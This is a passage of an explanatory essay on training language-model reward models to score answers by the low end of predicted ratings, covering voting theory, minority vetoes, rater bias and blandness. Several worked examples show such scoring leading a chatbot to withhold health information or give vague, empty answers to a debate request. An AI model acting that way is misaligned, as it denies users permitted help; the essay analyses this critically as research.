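Most reward models learn from comparisons, which contain even less information about the low end than ratings do. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons can't always identify the average value people place on an answer. They showed that for any method that learns one score per answer from unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers, there is some population whose average values rank the answers in a different order from the scores.

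Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, and this hides low quantiles as well as averages. Suppose two equally large groups of people compare answers J and K:

| | Group 1's ratings of J and K | Group 2's ratings of J and K | 5% quantile of J | 5% quantile of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 9 and 3 | 5 and 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Second population | 7 and 5 | 3 and 9 | 3 | 5 |

Group 1 prefers J and Group 2 prefers K in both populations, so the comparisons always split evenly. A learning method that uses only comparisons must give the same output for both populations, but J has the higher 5 percent quantile in the first and K does in the second. Knowing which group each rater belongs to wouldn't help, because each group makes the same choices in both populations.

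Each group's ratings change in a different way here, and the quantile depends on how one group's ratings compare with the other's. Rostek's point that relabelling the rating scale doesn't affect quantiles therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes the same relabelling for everyone.

A Gaussian reward model gets around the theorem only by assuming that scores are normally distributed and independent. If those assumptions are wrong, collecting more comparisons won't correct the result.

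Comparisons do recover the order of the averages in the special case described earlier, where hidden context causes the same variation for every answer. But in that case, every answer's 5 percent quantile is the same distance from its mean, so ranking answers by the quantile gives the same order as ranking them by the mean, and a low-end score adds nothing. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when a distributional reward model can accurately estimate the full range of values.

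Ratings on a scale provide some of the missing information if a 3 from one person means the same as a 3 from another, which isn't always true. Suppose 5 percent of raters are so strict that they always rate lower than everyone else. The 5 percent CVaR of every answer is then the average rating those people give it, and a policy trained on it would learn their tastes.

Despite this problem, learning directly from ratings seems to help. In *Diverging Preferences*, a model that predicted the probability of each rating on HelpSteer2 scored 0.65 at detecting response pairs that people disagreed on, where random guessing scores 0.5. Gaussian models scored 0.57 with the original loss and 0.58 with the revised one.

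### Predicted and actual ratings

Wang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2 to check a reward model's predicted range directly, by comparing the scores their diffusion model drew for each answer with the ratings people gave it. One of their measures was the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones.

| Prediction | Distance for helpfulness | Distance for correctness |
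|---|---|---|
| Diffusion reward model | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| The overall distribution of ratings, for every answer | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| One bell curve for every answer | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| A single score | 1.03 | 1.00 |

The diffusion model had the smallest distance for both helpfulness and correctness. On two other distance measures, it was again the best for helpfulness, but slightly worse for correctness than using the overall distribution for every answer.

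Even a perfect model would have a distance above zero, because a few ratings are a rough sample of what people think. If half of all people rated an answer 1 and half rated it 3, a model that predicted this exactly would still have an average distance of 0.375 points from a sample of four ratings.

A small distance between predicted and true ratings doesn't guarantee an accurate low end. If a model predicted that everyone would give answer C an 8, the distance would be only 0.21 points on the 10-point scale, but the predicted 1 percent quantile would be 7 points too high.

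Wang and colleagues' model predicted separate clusters of helpfulness ratings for 37.6 percent of answers whose ratings from people were at most one point apart, 55.5 percent of those whose ratings were two or more points apart, and 63.2 percent of those with both low and high ratings. The predictions therefore track disagreement only loosely. By these figures, about 53 percent of answers with predicted clusters had ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43 percent of all answers. Some apparent false positives may be real splits that a handful of raters didn't reveal.

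Strong splits are especially hard to predict from text. The researchers behind *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* used three collections of online comments that people had rated for offensive, hateful or toxic language, with averages of about 4 to 11 ratings per comment. They measured opposing views with an index:

opposition = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

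The shares are the proportions of raters who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. The index is 1 when half the raters choose the low end and half the high end, and 0 when at least one end has no raters. For comments with a true index near 1, the models predicted about 0.4, the value when 20 percent of raters choose one end and 80 percent choose the other.

How much this matters depends on how the low end is scored. If the reward model turned an even split into a 20 to 80 split, the 5 percent quantile would stay the same, because 20 percent is still more than 5. The standard deviation would fall by a fifth, so a penalty based on spread would be too small. A quantile computed from a bell curve would also be wrong.

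The researchers suggest three reasons for the underestimates. Strongly divisive comments were rare in the training data, a few careless ratings can make a comment look more divisive than it is, and some disagreement comes from raters' backgrounds, which the text doesn't reveal. The models overestimated disagreement on comments that everyone rated the same, rarely predicting zero variance. A cautious score based on such predictions would penalize uncontroversial answers too much and divisive ones too little.

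Predicting disagreement about chatbot answers may be harder still. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models with 8 to 671 billion parameters could estimate the share of people who would choose each label. On HelpSteer2, where people judged which of two answers was more helpful, the correlation between predicted and actual variance averaged between 0.10 and 0.18, depending on the prompt and type of model, and the best result was 0.23. Two smaller models fine-tuned on human labels did worse, at 0.00 and 0.02, although the same kinds of model reached 0.43 and 0.55 on hate speech.

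Ni and colleagues also tested pairs on which between a third and a half of raters disagreed with the majority. On the HelpSteer2 pairs, the best language model missed the true share by 18 percentage points on average. Always answering 50 percent would have done better, because it misses by at most 17 points on such pairs. Across all their datasets, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers usually did worse on contested items than similar models trained with RLHF. In a small sample of the reasoning models' transcripts on hate speech and emotion, the reasoning mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the rating guidelines in the same way.

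Training a model to predict disagreement can improve its estimates. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the probability p that a person would prefer answer B to answer A. When each pair had only one recorded vote y (1 for B and 0 for A), the training reward was 1 − (p − y)². If 70 percent of people prefer B, predicting 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79, while predicting 1 gives 0.7, so the model does best by reporting the true share.

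This training reduced the typical error of a 9-billion-parameter model from about 35 to 28 percentage points. But the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, which judged each pair while playing randomly chosen personas. So the result measures how well one model can predict another's simulated disagreement. Even perfect predictions of people's choices would not determine the low quantile, as the example of J and K shows.

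### Whom the raters leave out

The least favourable 1 percent of a dataset's raters may be very few people. MultiPref used 189 raters from the crowdwork platform Prolific, so 1 percent is about two people and 5 percent is about nine. HelpSteer2 used roughly 1,000 from the data-labelling company Scale AI, so 1 percent is about ten. Both datasets required fluent English, HelpSteer2 accepted only people based in the United States, and MultiPref selected raters partly by education.

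Developers may also remove disagreement before training. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out answers on which raters disagreed strongly, and *Diverging Preferences* had to restore them for its study. A reward model trained on the public version would have much less data on the low end.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on how researchers collect human labels for machine learning. It finds that projects often choose raters partly for how rarely they disagree with others. Workers with insecure jobs may give the answers they think the client wants, since disagreeing could cost them pay. The review also describes datasets that treat Western norms as universal and tend to miss the views of some groups, including disabled people, transgender and nonbinary people, and women in the Global South.

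More people now check labels suggested by a model instead of writing their own, and Munir and colleagues report that these checkers tend to accept plausible suggestions. A reward model trained on such labels would probably predict too narrow a range of judgments.

A low-end score can partly correct for a group that is underrepresented among raters, because the 5 percent CVaR can multiply a rater's weight by up to 20. A group that makes up 1 percent of raters can receive up to 20 percent of the weight, which is more than enough if it makes up 10 percent of users. But a group with no raters gets no weight at any risk level. HelpSteer2's raters were all in the United States, so a low quantile learned from it can't include an objection that only people elsewhere would raise.

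## Does scoring by the low end give dissenting minorities a veto?

A low quantile gives a large enough minority something close to a veto. Under the 10 percent quantile, if at least 10 percent of raters give an answer the lowest possible rating, that rating becomes the answer's score, however the other raters score it. This protects people whom an answer would harm, but it also lets a minority block an answer that others need.

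### How large the group has to be

Suppose most raters give an answer a 7 and a group of critics gives it a 1, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Share of critics | Mean | 10% quantile | 10% CVaR | Lowest single rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15% | 6.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1% | 6.94 | 7 | 6.4 | 1 |

If critics make up less than 10 percent of raters, they don't affect the quantile in this example, but they still lower the CVaR. If the other raters disagreed among themselves, a 5 percent group of critics would lower the quantile a little, from the 10th percentile of the other raters' ratings to about the 5.3rd.

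Scoring by the lowest single rating gives every rater a veto, which stops being useful as the number of raters grows. *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, 2021) explains that if there are at least as many voters as options, every option may be somebody's worst, so no rule that picks one option can promise each voter anything better than their worst. With fewer voters than options, a rule can let each voter strike some out. For example, five raters choosing among 32 answers could strike out six each and still leave two.

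### The college-aid example

The college-admissions chatbot described by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows why a developer might want to give a minority a veto. Suppose 20 percent of the customers come from low-income families. They give a 10 to an answer that includes advice about the Pell Grant and a 1 to an answer that omits it. Everyone else gives the first answer a 6 and the second a 7.

Four customers in five prefer to leave the grant out, so a majority vote would omit it. The mean score is higher with the grant included, 6.8 against 5.8, because the low-income students gain nine points each and the others lose only one. The 10 percent quantile is also higher with the grant included, 6 against 1.

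The result changes if low-income students are only 5 percent of customers. The 10 percent quantile of the answer without the grant rises to 7, so the quantile rule favors leaving the grant out. The mean also favors leaving it out, by 6.7 to 6.2. The 10 percent CVaR still favors including it, by 6 to 4, until the group falls below about 1.7 percent of customers. A quantile therefore protects a minority only if α is no larger than the minority's share, and the developer needs to know roughly how large the group is to choose such an α.

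People who value majority rule will object even when scoring by the quantile favors including the grant. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* criticizes standard RLHF because it can override the majority, and recommends a voting rule that doesn't. With only these two answers to choose from, that rule would always choose the one that omits the grant. But a majority can get its way on matters where it has little at stake. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a student union that buys paintings for its office. If most members like pop art and the president buys only what they like, the few with other tastes must work in an office they detest.

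### The mirror case

Suppose a user asks a health question, such as how a contraceptive works. Eighty-five percent of raters give a full answer a 9, and the 15 percent who object to the subject give it a 1. If the chatbot withholds the information, the majority give its answer a 5 and the objectors give it an 8.

| Score | College grants | Health information |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Include (6.8 to 5.8) | Give (7.8 to 5.45) |
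| Median | Omit (7 to 6) | Give (9 to 5) |
| 10% quantile | Include (6 to 1) | Withhold (5 to 1) |
| 10% CVaR | Include (6 to 1) | Withhold (5 to 1) |

The answer that omits the grant and the answer that gives the health information both have a 10 percent quantile of 1. The rule uses only the ratings, so it treats a student who loses a chance at college the same as a rater who disapproves of what someone else reads. Scoring by the median makes the opposite mistake, since it serves the 85 percent who want the health information but fails the low-income students.

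The mean gets both cases right with these numbers because it counts how much each side gains or loses. But it needs honest ratings on a scale that means the same to everyone, and it fails to protect the low-income students when there are few of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". They were comparing the mean with Borda count, which gives extreme preferences less weight. A low quantile or a CVaR can give the unhappiest raters far more weight than the mean does, so the warning applies even more strongly to those scores.

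A low score makes an answer rarer but doesn't forbid it. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model matters only through the policy that training produces. If the starting model gives and withholds the health information equally often and κ = 1, training on the mean makes the model about 10 times as likely to give the information as to withhold it. Training on the 10 percent quantile makes it 55 times as likely to withhold the information as to give it. With κ = 5, training on the quantile makes it only 2.2 times as likely to withhold it.

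The policy may also find a third answer. If the chatbot gave the information and briefly acknowledged the objections, the 85 percent might rate the answer 8 and the objectors 6. Scoring by the quantile would then favor this answer, whose mean of 7.7 is almost as high as that of the blunt one. This works when the objectors dislike how the chatbot presents the information. If they object to the information itself, they will keep giving every useful answer a 1.

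### Should every objection count?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences separates the two cases. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he called a preference personal if it concerns what one gets oneself and external if it concerns what other people get. He imagined a community choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who don't swim support the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own, which Dworkin considered a form of double counting.

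The low-income student who gives a 1 is expressing a personal preference, while a rater who would never ask about contraception but gives a 1 because they don't want others to read about it is expressing an external one. Dworkin worried mainly that a majority's external preferences could outweigh a minority's interests. Low-end scoring can do the reverse, magnifying a minority's external preferences until they outweigh the needs of most users.

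The economist John Harsanyi, who defended maximizing average welfare, excluded a narrower set of preferences, those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. A rater who sincerely believes contraception is wrong isn't malicious, so Harsanyi's test would probably keep the objection that Dworkin's would drop.

A developer could apply Dworkin's test in part by asking raters how useful an answer would be to them, or by collecting ratings only from people who ask such questions. But this would also remove some objections that should count. Help with stalking harms a person who never sees the conversation, while the person who asked for it may be delighted. It would also remove generous preferences, such as a wealthy student's wish that poorer classmates hear about the grant. To apply the test properly, a developer would need to know raters' reasons, which ratings don't usually include.

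*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that preferences are evidence about what a model should do but not the final standard. It calls for a procedure that evaluates preferences and distinguishes legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. On this view, ratings alone cannot settle the health case, whether they are scored by the mean or the low end.

Some methods instead discount dissent. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) treats the majority's opinion as correct and minority opinions as noise to filter out. The paper argues that this is often reasonable for removing toxic text or following instructions, but inappropriate when a model helps people form opinions or deliberate. For those settings, it recommends methods that account for underrepresented groups.

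### Voting by veto

Voting theorists have studied how to give minorities a limited veto. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes a procedure that the economist Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978. Each voter proposes one option, and the status quo is added to the list. The voters then take turns striking out the option they like least, which leaves one option that is nobody's worst.

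Hervé Moulin extended the idea to groups in 1981. In his version, a group with a share s of the voters can block up to ⌈m·s⌉ − 1 of the m options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core, and Moulin proved that this core always contains at least one option.

Ianovski and Kondratev give an example with 100 voters. Sixty prefer a to b and b to c, and 40 prefer b to c and c to a. A majority vote would choose a, the worst option for the 40. Under Moulin's rule, each group can block one option, so the 40 block a and the 60 block c, which leaves b. Ianovski and Kondratev suggest that the choice between a and b depends on what the vote is about. If the options are presidential candidates, b would face constant opposition from 60 percent of the public. If the options are meeting times, most people can presumably attend b, but a would leave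 the hall half empty.

Under Moulin's rule, larger groups can block more answers, whereas a low quantile lets a group block answers on its own only if it is above a certain size. Suppose there are 100 possible answers. Under the 10 percent quantile, a group of 15 percent can push all of them to the lowest score, while a united group of 5 percent can't do this to any. Under Moulin's rule, the larger group can block 14 answers and the smaller one 4.

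Because a language model can write an unlimited number of answers, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) measures a set of answers by its total probability instead of counting them. A group with share s of the voters can block an answer if all its members prefer other answers whose total probability is greater than 1 − s plus a small tolerance. In one example, a model writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. If that minority is 2 percent of voters, it can block the insult because it prefers the other 99 percent of answers, more than the 98 percent it needs. Scoring by the 10 percent quantile wouldn't protect a group this small if everyone else liked the insult.

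The rule also handles the health case better. Suppose the starting model gives the information in 95 percent of its answers. To force the model to withhold it, the 15 percent of people who object would have to agree on answers with a total probability above 85 percent, but the answers they prefer total only 5 percent. They can still block roughly the 15 percent of answers they like least, perhaps the most explicit ones.

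Its weakness is that it depends on what the starting model usually writes. If half of that model's answers omit the Pell Grant, low-income students prefer only the other half. They would need to prefer 80 percent to block an answer that omits it. The rule therefore protects minorities only from answers that the starting model rarely gives. Chooi and colleagues say that the starting distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model that hasn't yet had its final training, one fine-tuned for neutrality, or one that answers from the perspective of randomly chosen voters. Their experiments used preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, so the method still needs to be tested with real people.

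Protecting minorities can make the outcome worse for voters as a whole, and *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) measures this tradeoff for a family of voting rules. Each voter gives one point to each of their k favourite options, then casts k vetoes. Each veto takes one point from the voter's least favourite remaining option, and options already at zero when a veto reaches them drop out. With k = 1, the rule comes close to the best possible outcome for voters as a whole, in a sense defined below. With k equal to the number of options, it picks from the proportional veto core.

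Any group larger than 1/k of the voters can block an option that all its members rank last. To measure how much this can worsen the outcome, Kizilkaya and Kempe treat voters and options as points in space, with each voter wanting the winner to be close. The winner's total distance from the voters can be up to 2·min(k + 1, m) − 1 times the smallest possible total, where m is the number of options. With ten options, this factor is 3 for k = 1. It is 5 for k = 2, where only groups of more than half the voters can block, and 19 for k = 10, where any group of more than 10 percent can. These are worst cases, and the factor may usually be much smaller.

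### Dissenters who change from answer to answer

A low-end score is computed separately for each answer, so it doesn't show whether the same people are unhappy every time. Suppose a policy chooses between a bold and a cautious answer to each of 100 prompts. On every prompt, 90 percent of people would give the bold answer a 9 and 10 percent would give it a 1, while everyone would give the cautious answer a 7. Scoring by the 10 percent quantile favors the cautious answer every time, whether the 10 percent are the same people throughout or different people on each prompt.

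If the same 10 percent of people dislike the bold answer each time, they would average 1 with the bold answers and 7 with the cautious ones, so the rule protects them from a large and lasting loss. If a different, randomly chosen 10 percent dislike it each time, each person would average about 8.2 with the bold answers. Only someone who disliked more than 25 of the 100 bold answers would be worse off than with the cautious ones, and that would happen to about one person in 240,000. In that case, the low quantile makes almost everyone worse off, and there is no lasting minority for it to protect.

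Real disagreement is probably a mixture. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that some people hold minority preferences on formality, detail and communication style, and get a model that suits them on none of the three. If 20 percent of people are in the minority on each and the preferences are independent, only 0.8 percent are in the minority on all three, which is too few for a 5 or 10 percent quantile to protect.

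A developer who records which rater gave each rating can check whether the same people keep dissenting. For example, the developer can split the answers into two random halves and see whether the people who gave the lowest ratings in one half also did so in the other. If they didn't, the mean is probably the better score.

### Protecting named groups

Group-based methods address lasting dissent directly, by judging a policy by how well it serves each group over many answers. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort raters into groups by their choices and fit a separate reward model to each group. They estimate the groups and the reward models together with expectation-maximization, which alternates between assigning choices to groups and refitting the models. The policy then maximizes

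the smallest over groups u of { average over answers of Rᵤ(y) } − κ · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where Rᵤ(y) is the score that group u's reward model gives answer y.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model must fit some groups badly. Their lower bound on the mismatch grows as a group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. In a test with GPT-2 and film reviews, most raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive text but did not satisfy the preference for concision. The paper reports that MaxMin-RLHF outperformed existing methods with both GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B.

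The objective ignores group size, so a group of 0.5 percent counts as much as one of 99.5 percent, and the result depends heavily on how the groups are chosen. If people who object to health information form their own group, and all the prompts are health questions, the best policy without a KL penalty gives the information only 27 percent of the time, and both groups average 6.1. If training covers many subjects and the objectors like most of the other answers, they may not be the worst-off group, in which case their objection has no effect.

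The method can also work against a small group it seems designed to protect. In the college-aid example, low-income students give the inclusive answer a 10, while the majority gives it a 6. The majority is then the worst-off group, so the best policy omits the grant 40 percent of the time, and both groups average 6.4. If the policy had to give the same answer every time, it would include the grant. *Projection Optimization* (2025) places MaxMin-RLHF at one extreme of a family of ways to combine rewards, so less extreme compromises are possible.

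Group-robust preference optimization trains the policy directly on comparisons labeled by group. (It is unrelated to the GRPO algorithm described earlier.) *RLHF* (2025), a survey, describes a version based on DPO. During training, an adversary raises the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss, and the policy learns to reduce the weighted total loss. The survey cites another group's experiment in which this narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34 percent compared with DPO, without lowering the average win rate.

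A group can have high loss even when the model serves it well. If a group's members split evenly on every comparison, the lowest possible average loss is 0.69, whatever the policy does. If 90 percent of them agree, the minimum is 0.33. The adversary may therefore keep raising the weight of a divided group that training can't help.

Another approach is to stop giving everyone the same answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy that takes a user's groups as input, for example from account settings. A user can belong to several groups, and the method guarantees that no single fixed mix of answers would be much more popular with any group than the policy's own answers. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the smallest group shrinks. A group of 1 percent needs about ten times as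 many comparisons as a group of 10 percent.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. They measured distortion, the average rating under the best fixed mix divided by the average rating under the trained policy. For the worst-served group, distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a method that ignores groups, so that group got about 93 percent of the best achievable value instead of 78 percent. They also ran an exploratory test on six answers to one question, but a language model supplied the ratings.

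In the college-aid example, a policy of this kind could mention the grant only to low-income students, which would raise the mean to 7.6. In the health example, it could withhold the information only from objectors, which would give a mean of 8.85. But the chatbot would need to know who is poor and who objects, and users may not want to reveal this. A teenager in a family of objectors may also need the information, and sorting her by her family's views would keep it from her.

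### The incentive to exaggerate

A score that gives extra weight to low ratings rewards people for rating answers lower than they think the answers deserve. Suppose 90 percent of raters would honestly give answer M a 9 and answer N a 6, and the other 10 percent would give M a 7 and N an 8. M has the higher 10 percent quantile, 7 to 6. If the smaller group gives M a 1, N has the higher quantile, 6 to 1. M still has the higher mean, 8.2 to 6.2.

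If everyone exaggerates, giving a 10 to the answer they prefer and a 1 to the other, the means are 9.1 for M and 1.9 for N. The means then reflect only how many people prefer each answer, which is still some information. The 10 percent quantile is 1 for both answers, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Other rules also invite dishonesty. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ordinary comparison training does, because it implements Borda count. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a proposal to average people's preferences about how a self-driving car should behave in a crash. Each person's preferences form an arrow that points towards the outcomes they favour, and the car follows the average arrow. Even if everyone is honest, a minority wins less than its share of disputes. By the paper's formula, a minority of 30 percent wins 26 percent of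 disputes when the two groups' arrows are at right angles, and only 13 percent when they are 150 degrees apart. If both groups report strategically, a stable outcome doesn't always exist, and when one does, the majority wins every dispute.

Averaging can give a minority too little power, but a low quantile can give an organized minority too much. Part of this problem is unavoidable when a group decides several connected yes-or-no questions. Botan and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no rule that always gives the worst-off person the best possible outcome can also make honesty everyone's best strategy. A simpler case shows why. If one person wants a summary of 40 words and another wants 80, a rule that minimizes the larger disappointment chooses 60. If the first person claims to want no words at all, the rule chooses 40, the length that person actually wants.

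Majority judgment, a voting method by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, limits exaggeration by using the median. Voters grade each candidate from "excellent" down to "reject", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins, with a further rule for ties. The median is the 50 percent quantile, so Rostek's argument that quantiles discourage exaggeration applies to it. Voters who only want an answer to lose need about half of all votes to pull its median down to the lowest grade, but only a tenth to do the same to its 10 percent quantile. Raising the 10 percent quantile to the top grade would take more than 90 percent of all votes.

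Resisting exaggeration therefore disadvantages small groups. In the college-aid example, the median omits the grant, just as a majority vote does. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes an RLHF method with the same tradeoff. The method estimates each rater's reward function, makes a cautious allowance for estimation error, and takes the median across raters. Honesty is then approximately each rater's best strategy, and the possible gain from lying shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. But the policy can fall short of the best average reward, partly because the median differs from the average.

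How much a minority veto matters depends on who provides the ratings. Paid raters who judge a random sample of answers have little reason to exaggerate and rarely know how others will vote. Users who rate a chatbot's answers in public can organize a campaign, and under a 10 percent quantile they would need only a tenth of the ratings on a subject to control its score.

### Comparing one person's ratings with another's

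Scoring by the low end assumes that everyone uses the rating scale the same way, as the earlier example of strict raters showed. In the college-aid example, the rule protects the low-income students only because their rating of 1 is lower than the majority's 6.

A developer might try to avoid the assumption by rescaling each person's ratings so that their least favourite answer gets a 0 and their favourite gets a 1. With only the two college answers, the majority then gives inclusion a 0 and omission a 1, and the low-income students do the reverse. More than 10 percent of raters give each answer a 0, so both have a 10 percent quantile of 0 and the rule ranks them equally. Rescaling corrects for people who rate everything harshly, but it also removes the evidence that one group had much more at stake.

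Rescaling over many answers keeps more of this information. If a student scores most answers between 6 and 9, a single 1 still stands out. Majority judgment uses shared words instead of numbers, on the theory that people agree more about what "reject" means than about what a 1 means. Moulin's veto uses only each person's ranking, so it doesn't need to compare scores across people. But rankings, like comparisons between answers, leave out how strongly people feel, so the size of the group and the starting model's tendencies determine whose view prevails.

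## Does it make answers bland, and can that be avoided?

Scoring answers by the low end of predicted ratings can make them bland, because an answer that everyone finds mediocre can outscore one that most people love and a few people hate. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in a trained policy. Arithmetic shows when it should happen, and studies of related questions give some idea of how large the effect might be.

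### How a vague answer wins

Suppose a user asks for help arguing one side of a political debate. The policy could write a full answer that makes the case well, a refusal explaining that a chatbot shouldn't take sides, or a vague answer saying that the issue is complicated and thoughtful people disagree.

| Answer | Ratings | Mean | 10% quantile | 10% CVaR | Mean minus one standard deviation | Entropic value (β = 0.5) |
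|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85% give a 9, 15% give a 1 | 7.8 | 1 | 1 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Refusal | 20% give an 8, 80% give a 2 | 3.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Vague | Everyone gives a 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The 10 percent quantile and the 10 percent CVaR both pick the vague answer, whose mean rating is 3.8 points below the full answer's. The quantile switches to the full answer once α is above 15 percent, and the CVaR once α is above 24 percent. The other two cautious scores pick the full answer at these settings, but one switches to the vague answer when λ is above 1.33, and the other when β is above about 0.62.

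If the starting model writes the three answers equally often and κ = 1, training on the mean produces the full answer 97 percent of the time. Training on the 10 percent quantile produces the vague answer 84 percent of the time, the refusal 11 percent and the full answer 4 percent. This lowers the average rating from the starting model's 5.0 to 4.1.

The refusal loses here because most raters dislike it, so the rule doesn't automatically favour refusing. *Diverging Preferences* showed that real raters in its MultiPref sample disagree about refusals too. A refusal does well under a low quantile only when nearly all raters accept it, or when enough raters dislike each alternative.

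The vague answer wins only if raters tolerate it. If a tenth of them found it useless and gave it a 1, its 10 percent quantile would also be 1, and the refusal would win with a 2. The result therefore depends on what raters are asked, because people can easily agree with a statement that tells them nothing but are less likely to call it helpful. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system that uses AI personas to teach people to find consensus, scores quality separately from popular support. Its rubric assumes that an ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality, though the paper doesn't present this as a finding.

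### Less variety between answers

Low-end scoring can also make a policy repeat itself. Suppose users ask for a poem, and the starting model writes eleven poems equally often. Ten have distinctive styles, and each gets a 9 from half the raters and a 3 from the other half. The eleventh is generic and gets a 5 from everyone.

With κ = 1, training on the mean makes the generic poem rarer, at 3.5 percent of answers, while training on the 10 percent quantile raises its share to 42 percent. The chance that two users get the same poem is 9 percent with the mean and 21 percent with the quantile. Real raters often disagree about taste, so some of this effect is likely in creative writing.

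Ordinary preference training can also reduce variety, as the spread of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments showed. A study of cautious training therefore needs to compare its policy with one trained on the mean. Comparing it only with the starting model would mix any effect of caution with the loss of variety that RLHF causes anyway.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that a developer can recover variety by rewarding it, without necessarily lowering quality. The researchers used GRPO to train a model with a reward that includes variety in genre, tone and style. The model scored highest on quality and on the diversity reward, where it got 0.71 compared with 0.39 to 0.64 for the alternatives. Reinforcement learning tended to shorten the stories, so they added a penalty to keep the length steady. The diversity result is partly circular, because it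 measures what the model was trained on, and the study didn't involve low-end scores.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers to open-ended questions are, compares 25 human labels for each answer with models' ratings. The two correlated substantially less on the answers that people disagreed about most, both for ratings of single answers and for comparisons. The researchers suspect this is because the models were trained mainly on examples that people agreed about. A reward model's scores are therefore a poor guide to how much quality a cautious policy gives up on contested prompts.

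### What DARC's answers looked like

The nearest direct evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, whose DARC method chooses among sampled answers. They recorded answer lengths, which would show a collapse into very short replies. Across two models and two sets of prompts, ordinary best-of-n returned answers averaging 244 to 331 tokens (words or word fragments). The ε rule's averages ranged from 12 tokens shorter to 5 tokens longer. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, the difference was at most 2 tokens.

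When the researchers applied the rule to retrained policies, one average answer length fell from 282 to 232 tokens, but the others changed much less, some rising and some falling. A limit of 320 new tokens per answer left little room for long answers to differ in length. Length is also a weak test of blandness, because a vague answer can be as long as a specific one.

The three published examples are mixed evidence. In one, the user asked for the lyrics of a pop song's third verse, which doesn't exist. Ordinary best-of-n gave a rambling account of the song's structure and then lyric-like text, and five people rated the answer 3, 5, 6, 3 and 6. The ε rule's answer pointed out that there was no third verse and declined to give lyrics for copyright reasons. It was rated 8, 8, 7, 8 and 7, and it was better mainly because it was accurate. In the example about the ATF, the American firearms agency,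 a rater who gave the cautious answer an 8 also called it "a bit robotic". The examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often caution produces bland writing.

DARC also can't make answers blander than the ones it chooses from, because it only picks among 16 answers that an existing policy wrote. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can make a rare vague answer common.

### Consensus statements

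Some systems write a single statement that a group with different opinions can accept, which should make vagueness tempting. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built one with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 groups, to discuss questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The system worked as follows:

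1. Each member of a group wrote a short opinion.
2. The language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model read one member's opinion at a time and predicted how much that person would agree with each statement.
4. A formula combined the predictions into a score for the group, and the system returned the statement with the highest score.
5. Members rated the statement for agreement and quality on a seven-point scale.

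The formula has a setting, written t here, for how much weight to give the least satisfied members. If uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i,

group score = ( average over members of uᵢ^(1−t) )^(1/(1−t))

At t = 0 this is the mean, and as t grows it approaches the lowest member's score. At t = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean is used instead. Suppose four members of a group would give statement P a 7 and the fifth would give it a 2, while all five would give statement Q a 5. P has the higher mean, 6 to 5, and Q has the higher minimum, 5 to 2. Choosing between P and Q is the same as choosing between the full and the vague answer.

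Bakker and colleagues tested whether the setting mattered and found no reliable difference in the average or lowest agreement rating, so choosing for the least satisfied member had no detectable benefit or drawback. One likely reason is that the candidates were already attempts at consensus, so different settings may often have picked the same or similar statements. The formula would have more effect on a policy whose answers range from blunt to empty, like the three in the first example.

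More than 70 percent of the time, people preferred statements from the main system, which used the mean, to those of language models that were only prompted. They preferred its statements to the best opinion written by a person more than 65 percent of the time.

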